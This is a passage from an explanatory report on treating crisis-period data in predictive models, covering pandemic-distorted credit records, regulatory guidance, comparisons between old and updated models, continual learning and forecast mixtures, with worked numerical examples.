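A good outcome in 2026 does not prove that a low weight was the best choice in 2023, when the committee could not know how quickly excess mortality would fade. Some of the later improvement may have had other causes. About 40,300 deaths in the first half of 2026 involved flu or pneumonia, compared with at least 47,700 in the first half of each of the three previous years. In mallowstreet's *Mortality falls to record low* (2026), Laura McLaren of Hymans Robertson says it is still unclear whether the recent low mortality is temporary or the start of a trend.

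The committee may soon have to make that judgment. Under its guidelines, it should consider changing its method if mortality in a new year differs from the previous trend by more than 3.5 percent, or if life expectancy changes by more than 0.5 percent. In May 2026, it estimated that a 2 percent improvement in mortality over the year would raise life expectancy at 65 by around 1 percent in the version due in March 2027. By the end of July, the improvement was 2.3 percent.

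## Correcting credit records changed by emergency relief

The pandemic changed what credit records meant, so lenders had to do more than decide how much weight to give the data. Governments and banks let millions of borrowers postpone payments, and many who stopped paying still appeared in credit records as paying on time. A model trained on such records can learn to treat risky borrowers as safe. Mortality forecasters only had to decide how much weight to give the 2020 data, because a death that year counted the same as a death in any other year.

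### How a credit score is built

A credit score ranks borrowers by how likely they are to repay. *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis* (Lee and Lee, 2025) describes the usual way to build one. The lender makes a table with one row per past loan. Each row lists what the lender knew when it made the loan, such as the borrower's debts relative to income, and whether the loan was good or bad two or three years later. Lee and Lee call a loan bad if a payment is at least 60 days late.

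Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, then finds the weights that best link the characteristics to the outcomes:

log(odds of default) = c₀ + c₁s₁ + … + c_k s_k.

The s terms are the borrower's characteristics and the c terms are the weights. The lender usually converts the result into points, often scaled so that every 20 extra points double the odds of repayment. If a score of 600 means 25 good loans for each bad one, a score of 620 means 50.

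### Unpaid loans marked as current

In the United States, homeowners could ask for forbearance, which let them pause or reduce their mortgage payments without the loan appearing as overdue on their credit report (Liberty Street Economics, *Keeping Borrowers Current in a Pandemic*, 2021). Liberty Street Economics' *What Happens during Mortgage Forbearance?* (2021) reports that more than 6.1 million entered forbearance in the first year. About 8 percent of the mortgages that entered by May 2020 were already overdue. The record for most of these then changed to "current", in some cases without any payment, while about 30 percent stayed overdue on the record. Whether the record changed seems to have depended on the company that collected the payments.

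Credit reports treated homeowners who used forbearance as if they were still paying, so their credit scores rose. Liberty Street Economics' *What's Next for Forborne Borrowers?* (2021) reports that their average score rose by 14 points between March 2020 and March 2021, compared with 7 points for other homeowners. Among forbearance users who started below 620, the average rise was 57 points, because an unbroken run of payments helps most when the earlier record contains missed ones.

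Part of the 57-point rise reflected real improvement. Forbearance users reduced their credit card debt by 23 percent, compared with 15 percent for other homeowners. Some of the rise may also be regression to the mean, since people with unusually low scores tend to move up anyway. But in March 2021, forbearance users were behind on 5.8 percent of their car loans, credit cards and other consumer debts, a percentage point more than a year earlier, while the figure for other homeowners had stayed at about 2 percent. The users' average score had therefore risen while they were falling further behind on debts that mortgage relief didn't cover.

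Each month, 30 to 40 percent of borrowers in forbearance still made their payment, so counting all of them as bad borrowers would not solve the problem. The lender's choice of record matters more, because the companies that collected mortgage payments reported unpaid loans as overdue to the investors who owned the loans, even when credit reports listed them as current.

### Which loans are affected

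Relief can distort either the inputs or the outcome in a row of training data, but usually not both for the same loan. Suppose relief lasted from the start of 2020 to the end of 2021, and the lender records each outcome exactly two years after making the loan.

| Loan made in | Characteristics recorded | Outcome recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | Before relief | Before relief |
| 2018–19 | Before relief | During relief |
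| 2020–21 | During relief | After relief |

Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, reports that many lenders left out loans made in 2020 and 2021. In this example, doing so removes the inflated scores but keeps the loans with unreliable outcomes, which were made in 2018 and 2019. An advertiser whose tracking tag broke can make the same mistake by excluding only clicks from the days it was broken.

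### A risky group that looks safe

Suppose a lender has 8,000 borrowers who work in offices and 2,000 who work in restaurants. In a normal year, 2 percent of the office workers and 12 percent of the restaurant workers default. In the relief year, just as many cannot pay, but 200 of the restaurant workers who cannot pay have payment holidays and are recorded as "current".

| | Borrowers | Unable to pay | Recorded defaults | Recorded default rate |
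|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 8,000 | 160 | 160 | 2% |
| Restaurant workers | 2,000 | 240 | 40 | 2% |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | 200 | 2% |

Relief has halved recorded defaults. A model trained on that year's records rates restaurant workers as safe as office workers, which raises a restaurant worker's score by about 55 points on the scale above.

During the second wave of infections, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, advised banks to avoid data from the pandemic economy when they rebuilt their models, or to use it with caution. Its *COVID-19 Banking Checklist* also told them to log every relief measure, every policy change and the accounts affected, so that someone with no experience of the crisis could later understand the data. In the example, such a log would identify the 200 restaurant workers, so the lender could leave out only their rows. Marking all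 such borrowers as defaults would be riskier, because some people who took real payment holidays could have paid.

In *How Will Pandemic-Era Data Be Modeled?* (2021), the risk modeler Tony Hughes wrote that leaving out pandemic data "lacks any and all scientific merit" because it assumes the period contains nothing useful for later predictions. Hughes accepted that exclusion would work if pre-pandemic conditions returned, but thought it would never be the best choice. Hughes was almost as critical of including the data without adjustment, which he expected to be the most common choice. As a compromise, he recommended dummy variables, the explicit crisis terms that economists also used.

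The next table applies these treatments to the example, using one normal year and one relief year. The correct rates are 2 and 12 percent.

| Treatment of the relief year | Estimated normal rate, office workers | Estimated normal rate, restaurant workers |
|---|---|---|
| Included without adjustment | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Given a quarter of the normal weight | 2.0% | 10.0% |
| One dummy for all borrowers | 2.7% | 9.3% |
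| A separate dummy for each group | 2.0% | 12.0% |
| Excluded | 2.0% | 12.0% |

Using a single dummy amounts to assuming that relief reduced everyone's odds of default in the same proportion, so the model overestimates the risk of office workers and underestimates that of restaurant workers. Separate dummies for each group give the right answer, but only because they stop the relief year from influencing either group's estimate, which for this one characteristic is equivalent to excluding that year. They are better than exclusion only if the model has other characteristics, such as loan size, whose effect on risk stayed the same during relief.

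Hughes suggested a version of this that uses dummy variables to change the effect of some characteristics during the pandemic. The dates are hard to choose because the crisis began suddenly but payment holidays ended gradually. Hughes warned that predictions could be sensitive to how the modeler defines the dummies.

### Separating the economy from the borrower

Breeden, who works at the firm Deep Future Analytics, proposes measuring the effect of the pandemic first and then holding it fixed while building the score. The method begins with an age-period-cohort model, which splits the risk of default into three parts:

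log(odds of default) = F(a) + G(v) + H(t).

F(a) is the lifecycle, the usual risk for a loan of age a. G(v) is the quality of loans made at date v. H(t) is the environment at calendar date t, which affects all loans alike. Actuaries divide death rates similarly, by age, year of birth and calendar year.

The environment part combines everything that changed defaults on a given date, including unemployment, government payments and forbearance. Breeden estimates it from the defaults themselves. An earlier attempt used an index of people receiving an income from work or the government, but this missed the effect of payment relief.

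The three parts are hard to separate because a loan's age is always the current date minus the date it was made. A steady rise in defaults could therefore come from a worsening economy or from increasingly weak borrowers. Breeden separates them by assuming the environment has no long-run trend, which is more plausible when the data cover several recessions. The mortgage data used here start in 1999.

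To build the score, Breeden writes one row for every month of every loan instead of one row per loan. Leaving aside terms for the date the loan was made, the equation is

log(odds of default this month) = F(a) + H(t) + c₁s₁ + … + c_k s_k.

The regression takes F and H as fixed inputs, called offsets, and fits only the weights on the borrower's characteristics. If relief halves the odds of default in some month, H is about −0.7 for that month. H then accounts for the drop in defaults, so the weights need not make that month's borrowers look safer.

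A single offset corrects the average but cannot correct a ranking that relief has distorted. In the example, a model trained only on the relief year with an offset of −0.7 would estimate a normal default rate of 4 percent for both groups, which is the right overall rate but still makes restaurant workers look as safe as office workers. Breeden found no clear difference in the environment between bands of credit scores, which supports using a single offset for those mortgages. The offset also doesn't correct inflated credit scores among the borrower's characteristics.

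### What the mortgage tests found

Breeden tested the method on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages that the companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought from US lenders. The scores used seven characteristics, including the borrower's credit score, the interest rate and the loan's size relative to the home's value. Breeden trained separate models on Fannie Mae loans from 2016–17, 2018–19, 2020–21 and 2022–23, and a fifth on all eight years. Each model was then tested on every period and on Freddie Mac loans, which were not used in training.

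The table shows how well models trained on earlier data ranked Fannie Mae loans in 2022–23 by risk. The tests measured ranking with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 for a random order and 1 if every borrower who defaulted ranks as riskier than every borrower who didn't. Boosted trees are a machine-learning method that adds together the predictions of many small decision trees.

| Training data | Logistic regression, no offset | Logistic regression, with offset | Boosted trees, no offset | Boosted trees, with offset |
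|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| 2018–19 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| 2020–21 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The tree models learned many patterns from the pandemic years that did not hold later, and the offset prevented most of the resulting damage. The same models improved from 0.37 to 0.47 on Freddie Mac loans. Logistic regression was less affected by the pandemic data and did not improve with the offset.

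These figures do not show that a lender should keep the pandemic years in its training data. Models trained only on earlier data ranked the 2022–23 loans at least as well as the corrected pandemic models. Breeden concludes that including the pandemic data improved the scores, but none of the tests compares a model trained on all years with one that omits only 2020 and 2021. In a March 2025 draft, Breeden made the stronger claim that the corrected pandemic model did better in every period than models trained on those periods. The draft's results contradict this claim, and the published version omits it.

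The models' Gini coefficients improved by an average of 0.28 in tests on 2020–21. But the model trained on 2016–17 data, which included no pandemic records to correct, improved almost as much, from 0.46 to 0.73. Breeden's explanation is that the offsets help a model learn which borrowers are risky in themselves. More likely, the models could tell bad months from good ones because the tests gave them the actual environment for each month. If three-quarters of defaults occurred in a quarter of the monthly records, a model that could only identify the bad months would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.5. Identifying bad months doesn't help a lender choose among people who apply on the same day.

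The mortgage records may also have been distorted in the opposite direction from those in the example. Breeden writes that forbearance suppressed defaults, but investors' records counted unpaid loans as overdue, and defaults jumped in June 2020 in the Freddie Mac data that Lee and Lee used. The tests therefore give little evidence about credit reports in which relief made unpaid loans look current.

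### Rules for banks in Europe

Large banks may use their own models to calculate their capital requirements, so a model that learns from defaults suppressed by emergency relief could leave a bank with too little capital. The European Banking Authority addressed this in *Principles that should be applied in ensuring representativeness of the IRB-relevant data* (2022), which separates the ranking of borrowers from calibration, the step that sets the default rate for each rank. For the ranking, a bank can deal with unrepresentative data by choosing a suitable sample. For calibration, it should keep all the data, but adjust the estimate and add a margin for the uncertainty.

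The EBA also told banks to postpone any recalibration that would lower their long-run default rates until they were sufficiently certain the improvement would last. Suppose a bank has ten years of data with an average default rate of 4 percent, followed by two relief years at 2 percent. The average falls to 3.7 percent. If relief only delayed the defaults, and the rate is 6 percent for the next two years, the average returns to 4 percent. A bank that recalibrated after the relief years would have held less capital just before defaults rose.

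The EBA's advice depended on the kind of relief. If a significant share of a bank's loans had payment holidays or state guarantees, the bank was to treat low default rates as a sign that the data were unrepresentative. Governments had used wage support and tax relief in earlier crises, so the EBA did not presume that these made the data unrepresentative unless a measure was new. If estimated risk had fallen significantly since the end of 2019, banks also had to check whether the new input values had ever occurred in the data used to build the model. If not, one option was to treat those values as missing.

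Relief years can still make up much of a calibration sample. According to the consultancy Zanders, the European Central Bank's revised guide requires at least five years of data. If a bank with only five years of data calibrated a model at the end of 2024, two of those years would be 2020 and 2021.

The UK's bank regulator, the Prudential Regulation Authority, told banks that a payment deferral was not necessarily a good indicator of default, according to JD Supra. However, Financial Institutions News reports that the regulator thought the help lenders later tailored to individual borrowers was likely to be as good a warning sign as before the pandemic. A model that uses one yes-or-no input for any kind of payment relief would lose this distinction.

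### Three treatments in one US proposal

The US Federal Reserve tests every year whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its credit card model for the 2025 test used no data from 2020 or later. In October 2025, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* proposed adding data up to June 2023, along with a pandemic indicator that changes the effect of unemployment on defaults. Without the indicator, the added data would make the model much less sensitive to unemployment.

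Suppose that in three ordinary quarters unemployment rose by 0, 1 and 2 percentage points, and the default rate rose by 0, 0.3 and 0.6 points. A straight line through these figures predicts that a 5-point rise in unemployment would add 1.5 points to the default rate. In a fourth quarter, during a pandemic, unemployment rose by 10 points, but government support reduced the default rate by 0.5 points. A line fitted to all four quarters predicts almost no change in defaults after a 5-point rise in unemployment, so it would be useless for a stress test.

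The Federal Reserve proposed to estimate the time between a mortgage default and the sale of the home using only data from 2005 to 2019, because bans on foreclosure had lengthened the process during the pandemic and were unlikely to return in a future recession. For corporate loans, it proposed to keep the pandemic data but stop using unemployment and economic output as inputs. The model would instead use the extra interest paid by companies with middling credit ratings, which had kept a stable relationship with defaults.

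These choices seem sensible because each depends on how the pandemic affected that particular quantity. They did not take effect immediately. The Federal Reserve (2026) said in February that it would generally use the 2025 models for the 2026 test while it reviewed public comments, and none of the exceptions it listed concerned pandemic data.

Other lenders have had less specific guidance. Breeden reported in November 2025 that most organizations had either excluded data from 2020 and 2021 or included it without adjustment. Model validators and bank examiners disagreed about whether to require one of these approaches or let the developer decide.

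### How the borrowers did later

In May 2021, New York Fed economists estimated in Liberty Street Economics how many defaults forbearance might be hiding. That March, 2.9 percent of homeowners with a mortgage were in forbearance and not paying. If all of them fell seriously behind when the program ended, the share of seriously overdue borrowers would rise from 0.9 to about 3.8 percent, compared with 1.3 percent before the pandemic. The economists called this a conservative assumption and did not expect all of them to fall behind, since high house prices let many sell their homes instead.

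Later results suggest that models trained during the relief period underestimated risk, though relief may not have been the cause. Lee and Lee fitted a model to Freddie Mac loans made up to June 2021 and tested it on loans made in July 2021. The model underpredicted defaults on the July loans in 2022 and 2023. A score for default within six months, derived from the same model, had a Gini coefficient of 0.64 on the training data and 0.40 on the later loans. They suggest that the economy had changed. Breeden found that mortgages made from 2022 to 2024 were riskier than their recorded characteristics would predict, and attributes this to the sudden rise in interest rates, which changed who applied. Neither study measured how many people whose scores rose during forbearance later defaulted, so the share of the error that came from inflated scores is unknown.

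For student loans, the effect on credit records lasted much longer. Most US student debt went into automatic forbearance in the first weeks of the pandemic. *Credit Score Impacts from Past Due Student Loan Payments* (Liberty Street Economics, March 2025) estimated that the return of negative reporting would affect more than nine million borrowers. A lender that excluded only 2020 and 2021 would still train its model on later records that omitted missed student loan payments.

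## Choosing between the old model, the updated model and one that switches

Excluding, down-weighting or correcting an episode's data produces a new model, but the owner still has to decide whether to use it. A model that has learned from one crisis will usually do better in the next crisis but may do worse between crises. The right choice depends on how much of the future will resemble the crisis, so the owner needs to know how each model performs in each kind of period.

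### The comparison to run before deployment

The old model is the checkpoint from before the episode, and the updated model has also learned from the episode. A switching model contains both and uses a detector to choose between them. The owner should score all three on data from normal times, from the episode and from the period after it, and keep the nine scores separate. The scores from the later period help show whether the episode was a one-off shock. If the old model still does badly in that period, part of the change has probably lasted.

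A model can look good on records it learned from, so the owner has to hold back some normal data and some of the episode's data before fitting. A test of the switching model should also give its detector the data in the order it arrived, with outcomes delayed as they would be in practice. If an analyst supplies the dates of the episode instead, the test measures only how well the model would work with a perfect detector.

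Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu activity from people's searches, illustrates why the scores should stay separate. Google built the original model on ordinary flu seasons. In September 2009 it updated the model with data from the first months of the H1N1 swine flu pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared both models with official figures on the share of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The errors in the table are in percentage points of visits.

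| Period | Correlation, original | Correlation, updated | Typical error, original | Typical error, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pandemic | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| First wave, March to August 2009 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Second wave, August to December 2009 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Both waves together | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 0.5 |

Over both waves together, the original model's correlation was as high as before the pandemic, even though the model failed in the first wave. In the second wave, its estimates rose and fell at the right times but were much too low, an error that correlation doesn't reflect. One reason for the low estimates was that people searched less for complications such as pneumonia, which had made up 42 percent of the original model's search volume.

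Google trained the updated model on data from the first wave, so its score for those months is not a fair test. The model did well in the second wave, but *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that it later substantially overestimated the 2012–13 flu season and placed the peak three weeks late.

How well an old model appears to hold up also depends on when it is tested. Müller and Salathé (2020), in *Addressing machine learning concept drift reveals declining vaccine sentiment*, trained models to classify tweets about vaccines and tested them on later tweets. The first model soon lost 5 to 10 percent of its initial performance, recovered in the fall of 2019, and then dropped to about 20 percent below its initial level in early 2020. A test in the fall of 2019 would have made the old model look fine. Models retrained every 90 days detected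 a decline in vaccine sentiment during the pandemic that a model trained in August 2018 and never updated largely missed.

### How common a crisis has to be

Suppose the old model's loss, the average cost of its errors, is 1.0 in normal times and 5.0 in a crisis. The updated model's loss is 1.4 in normal times and 2.0 in a crisis. If a share p of future time is crisis, the expected losses are

old model: 1.0 × (1 − p) + 5.0 × p = 1.0 + 4.0p

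updated model: 1.4 × (1 − p) + 2.0 × p = 1.4 + 0.6p.

The two models have equal loss when 3.4p = 0.4, where p is the share of future time spent in crisis, so the updated model is better only if p is more than about 12 percent. At 5 percent, the old model's loss is 1.20 and the updated model's is 1.43.

An average over the test data gives the right answer only if the test data contain the same share of crisis periods as the future will. If half the test data came from the crisis, the averages would be 3.0 for the old model and 1.7 for the updated one, and the owner would probably choose the wrong model. If the models are scored separately on normal and crisis periods, the owner can weight the scores by any share of crisis that seems realistic. A rough estimate may be enough, since an owner who expects a crisis share between 3 and 8 percent should keep the old model.

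The losses must also reflect how much harm the errors do. If an error of a given size did three times as much harm in a crisis as in normal times, the crisis losses would be 15 for the old model and 6 for the updated one, and the updated model would be better once crises made up more than about 4 percent of the time. A hospital that runs short of beds in a crisis might reasonably use this weighting.

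### Evidence from hospitals

*Impact of the Covid-19 pandemic on the performance of machine learning algorithms* (Andonov, Ulm and colleagues, 2023) compares an old and an updated model for predicting which surgical patients at a university hospital in Munich will die in the hospital. The old model used records of 107,468 patients from before the pandemic. The updated model also used records of 2,251 patients from the first wave, in April and May 2020. The researchers built each model twice, once with boosted trees and once with a neural network.

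Each score below is the probability that a model predicts a higher risk for a patient who died than for one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Patients scored | Trees, old | Trees, updated | Network, old | Network, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First wave | 0.914 | – | 0.914 | – |
| June to September 2020 | 0.931 | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.747 |
| October 2020 to May 2021 | 0.944 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.912 |
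| June to October 2021 | 0.944 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.884 |

The old models scored 0.951 and 0.942 before the pandemic and did worse during the first wave. After the wave, the updated models, especially the neural network, did worse than the old ones. Andonov and colleagues concluded that hospitals should avoid retraining too early, because the changes may be temporary. They suggest running the old and updated models in parallel for a time and comparing the results.

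That is good advice, but this study is weak evidence that the first-wave data did the harm. First-wave patients made up only 2 percent of the updated model's training data, and only 22 patients died in that wave. The updated network also scored 0.877 on held-out patients from its own training period, compared with 0.942 for the old one. The researchers tuned each model afresh, so this gap suggests that the second round of training simply went worse.

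The summer 2020 scores for the old and updated tree models may not cover the same patients. The updated model caught 46 percent of deaths, and that share and its margin of error match 6 deaths out of 13. The old model's figures match 41 out of 61, and 61 patients died in that period. By the second wave, the two models were practically equal. The study gives no separate score for the updated models in the first wave, so the benefit of updating is unknown.

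A larger study in Toronto supported updating. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, used records of 143,049 patients at seven hospitals to predict death within two weeks. Because outcomes arrive late, their detector instead compares the model's recent outputs with earlier ones. If the two sets differ too much, the model is updated on the latest 60 days of data. In a simulation covering March 2019 to August 2020, this worked better than updating at fixed intervals or not updating at all. Longer training periods made the model lose earlier knowledge.

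The size of the reported benefit is hard to believe. Subasri and colleagues report that the updated model scored 0.44 higher than the unchanged one, on the same scale as in the table. The maximum score is 1, so the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, yet their basic model scored between 0.75 and 0.87 on the main groups of diagnoses. The data also end in August 2020, too early to show whether the updated model did worse once hospitals returned to normal.

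Sometimes the old model needs no update. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* followed a tool that helps doctors decide when to take blood cultures. From October 2021 to September 2022, the tool scored 0.78, within the range of its original tests, although 328 of the cases had COVID-19 and its training data included no such patients.

### Learning without forgetting

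The owner would not have to choose if the updated model were as good as the old one in normal times. *Continual learning* is the study of how to train a model on new material without losing what it learned before. This is difficult because the old and new abilities depend on the same parameters. If training changes them freely, the model adapts quickly but may lose much of its earlier ability, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Keeping the changes very small reduces forgetting but also limits how much the model learns.

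One remedy is replay, which mixes some old examples into the new training data. Another is to penalize changes to the parameters that mattered most for the old task. Training then minimizes

loss on new data + λ × sum of [importance of each parameter × (new value − old value)²],

where a larger λ protects the old behavior more strongly. A third remedy is to leave the old parameters alone and add separate ones for the new task, as Alibaba did for its promotions.

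These remedies cannot preserve both behaviors if the same input should produce a different output in a crisis. Suppose the water shop's model has only one number, which should be 100 in normal times and 300 in a storm. Replaying equal numbers of normal and storm days, or using a penalty that counts as much as the new data, gives 200, which is wrong in both cases. The model can keep both behaviors only if an input, such as a storm warning, distinguishes storms from normal times.

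A language model often gets this information from the request, because a chemistry question looks different from an instruction to use a software tool. Developers can also supply it by training a behavior only in a stated context. Forgetting is therefore easier to avoid in language models than in the water shop, though it still happens.

Researchers disagree about what causes the forgetting. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate answers that usually come from elsewhere, whereas in reinforcement learning it produces its own answers and receives rewards for them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better when both methods performed similarly on the new task. In its experiments, the amount of forgetting depended on how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the original model.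 *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but attributed it to training on the model's own answers.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute that explanation. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model to use software tools, and compared different training step sizes and numbers of examples per step. With smaller steps and fewer examples per step, the model scored 1.03 points lower on the tool test but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. The tool test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is about one question.

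A developer who looked only at the new task would have chosen the settings that caused severe forgetting. Joshi and colleagues propose two better rules. Under the first, the developer adds the gain on the new task to the change in the average score on earlier abilities, and picks the settings with the highest total. Under the second, the developer considers only settings that keep the loss of earlier abilities below a fixed limit, and picks the ones with the largest gain on the new task. Their test of earlier abilities includes coding, mathematics, general knowledge and the refusal of harmful requests.

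The first rule weights both scores equally, but a developer could weight them by expected use, as in the break-even calculation. If a point on either score is worth the same, the settings that cause more forgetting are better only when the new task will make up more than 90 percent of use.

Replay also works well in language models, even in small amounts. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that one model lost an average of 13.9 points on earlier tasks when it learned a series of new ones. Ordinary replay with 1 percent of the old material reduced the loss to roughly 4 points. Replay based on the model's own outputs reduced it to 2.3 points with 1 percent and to 0.7 points with 10 percent.

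### Storing a model for each set of conditions

If a crisis is likely to return, the owner can store the crisis model and reuse it later, so that one set of parameters does not have to fit both behaviors. Researchers call conditions that return *recurring concepts*. Lu and colleagues note that reusing an old model can save much of the effort of training a new one.

Anderson, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams*, describe an algorithm of this kind. It runs two models side by side, one started from scratch after the last change and one copied from a library of stored models. The more accurate of the two supplies the predictions, and a detector monitors its errors. The algorithm then works as follows:

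1. When errors begin to rise, the detector issues a warning. Both models stop learning, and new examples go into a buffer.
2. If errors fall again, the algorithm empties the buffer and both models resume learning.
3. If errors rise far enough, the detector declares a change. The algorithm saves the more accurate of the two current models in the library.
4. It tests every stored model on the buffer and copies the best one. If the buffer holds ten examples and three stored models get 6, 3 and 9 of them right, it copies the third.
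5. It also trains a new model on the buffer. The copy and the new model then run side by side until the next change.

Suppose the water shop's detector declares a change on the second day of a new storm. The algorithm saves the current model and finds that the model from the last storm fits the buffer best. The shop can use a copy of that older model at once instead of spending days relearning how people buy in a storm. If this storm differs from the last one, the new model will soon be more accurate and take over. Only the copy learns from the new data, so the stored original doesn't change.

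The algorithm also keeps the library small. If two models are right or wrong together on at least 95 percent of examples, it keeps only the one with the better overall record. Each model also starts with 15 points, loses one at every change in which the algorithm does not reuse it, and gains 15 when it does. The algorithm deletes any model that reaches zero. This could be a serious problem for rare crises, because if the detector declares a change once a month, a crisis model that is not reused disappears after 15 months. To keep a pandemic model for the next pandemic, its owner would have to exempt it from deletion.

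This algorithm ranked highest for accuracy among the six methods that Anderson and colleagues tested on artificial data in which three to five sets of conditions kept returning. A method that combines many decision trees was generally more accurate on eight real data sets, which did not reliably contain returning conditions. Conditions in the artificial data changed 400 times, so each set returned dozens of times. But a business may see only one or two storms or lockdowns before it needs the stored model.

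Another weakness is waiting for the detector before checking the library. *A Probabilistic Framework for Adapting to Changing and Recurring Concepts* (2024) points out that methods that do this evaluate stored models only once the current one seems to have failed. If the current model becomes only slightly worse, a much better stored model may stay unused.

### What a poor detector costs

Suppose a switching model uses a detector to choose between the old and updated models from the break-even example. If the detector wrongly chooses the updated model on 12.5 percent of normal days and the old model on 10 percent of crisis days, the switching model's loss is 1.05 in normal times and 2.3 in a crisis. The last column of the table shows the results with a poor detector, which chooses wrongly on 30 percent of normal days and half of crisis days.

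| Share of time in crisis | Old model | Updated model | Switching model | Switching model, poor detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| 2% | 1.08 | 1.41 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.43 | 1.11 | 1.24 |
| 12% | 1.48 | 1.47 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 20% | 1.80 | 1.52 | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 60% | 3.40 | 1.76 | 1.80 | 2.55 |

With the good detector, the switching model beats both others if crises take up between about 2 and 54 percent of the time. With the poor detector, it is worse than the old model at 5 percent and worse than the updated model at 20 percent. When crises are rare, false alarms cause most of the harm because normal days far outnumber crisis days. At 5 percent, switching beats keeping the old model only if the share of crisis days the detector catches is at least 2.5 times the share of normal days with a false alarm. At 2 percent, that ratio must be at least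 6.5.

A detector that identifies every change correctly but slowly can also remove the switching model's advantage. Suppose it takes three days to detect the start of a crisis and three days to detect its end. If crises last ten days and fill 5 percent of the time, the switching model's loss is 1.10, still below the old model's 1.20. If they last only three days, the crisis model takes over just as each crisis ends, and the switching model's loss is 1.22.

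Anderson and colleagues measured how the choice of change detector affected their algorithm's accuracy. On one artificial data set, accuracy was 87.7 percent when they signaled each of the 400 changes to the algorithm 60 examples after it happened. With three real detectors, it was 83.9, 82.2 and 79.2 percent. The detector with the lowest accuracy declared 930 changes. On another data set, the same detector reduced accuracy from 88.0 to 77.2 percent. On the easiest data set, the real detectors did slightly better than the delayed signals, probably because they reacted in fewer than 60 examples.

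Economists have had similar trouble with models that switch between regimes such as growth and recession. *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* shows mathematically, for a simple case, that a small error rate in predicting the next regime is enough to lose the benefit of having the correct model. Bessec and Bouabdallah simulated many such models in *What Causes The Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?* and found that wrongly predicted regimes were the main source of error.

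The test period may explain part of this poor record. According to *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015), most tests covered an unusually calm period, in which a model without switching is hard to beat. In the same work, forecasts improved greatly when they allowed for uncertainty about the current regime.

The water shop can average its two forecasts instead of choosing one. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that tomorrow is a storm day with sales of 300 cases, and otherwise sales will be 100. If the shop uses the more likely forecast of 100, its expected squared error is 12,000. Weighting the two forecasts by their probabilities gives a forecast of 160 and lowers the expected squared error to 8,400.

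### Mixing electricity forecasts during a lockdown

Forecasters of electricity demand used a similar method in 2020. They ran many models at once and mixed the results, giving more weight to the models that had recently been accurate. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) writes the mixture as

forecast = p₁ × forecast 1 + p₂ × forecast 2 + … + p_N × forecast N,

where the weights p change after every observation. No detector has to declare a change, and every model stays available even when its weight is low.

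*Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) tested this approach at the French electricity company EDF. All the models started from data for 2012 to August 2019. The table gives their average errors as a percentage of demand.

| Forecast | September 2019 to March 15, 2020 | First month of lockdown | April 16 to June 7, 2020 |
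|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.4% | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Continuously updated | 1.3% | 3.7% | 1.9% |
| Continuously updated, with a sudden break at lockdown | – | 2.7% | 1.6% |
| Old model, treating every day as a Saturday | 8.3% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| Mixture without the Saturday model | 1.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Mixture with the Saturday model | 1.3% | 2.5% | 1.5% |

The mixture did almost as well as the best single model before the lockdown and better than any of them afterward. Continuous updating also did no harm in normal times, so the old model had no advantage in this case.

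The Saturday model improved the mixture in the first month even though its own forecast was the worst in the table. During the lockdown, the daily pattern of demand resembled a Saturday's, but total demand was higher than this model predicted. The other models predicted too much, so the errors partly canceled out. If demand is 55 gigawatts and two forecasts are 60 and 50, each is wrong by 5, but their average is right. Scoring each model separately and discarding the worst would have lost this benefit, so the comparison should include the mixture.

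Obst and colleagues also used data from Italy, where the lockdown began a week earlier. They measured how the Italian model's parameters had changed and applied similar changes to the French model. In the first two days of the French lockdown, the adjusted model had a typical error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the old model. From mid-April its average error was 6.1 percent, about twice the old model's, because Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand. A stored crisis model may therefore be useful only for the first few days, until models that learn from current data have adapted.

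The mixture still needed some human judgment. Obst and colleagues added the Saturday model and several others only when the lockdown began, and gave each one-twelfth of the total weight. Choosing when to add models is easy when a government announces the date, but harder when a crisis develops gradually. Their data also end in early June 2020, before life in France had fully returned to normal.

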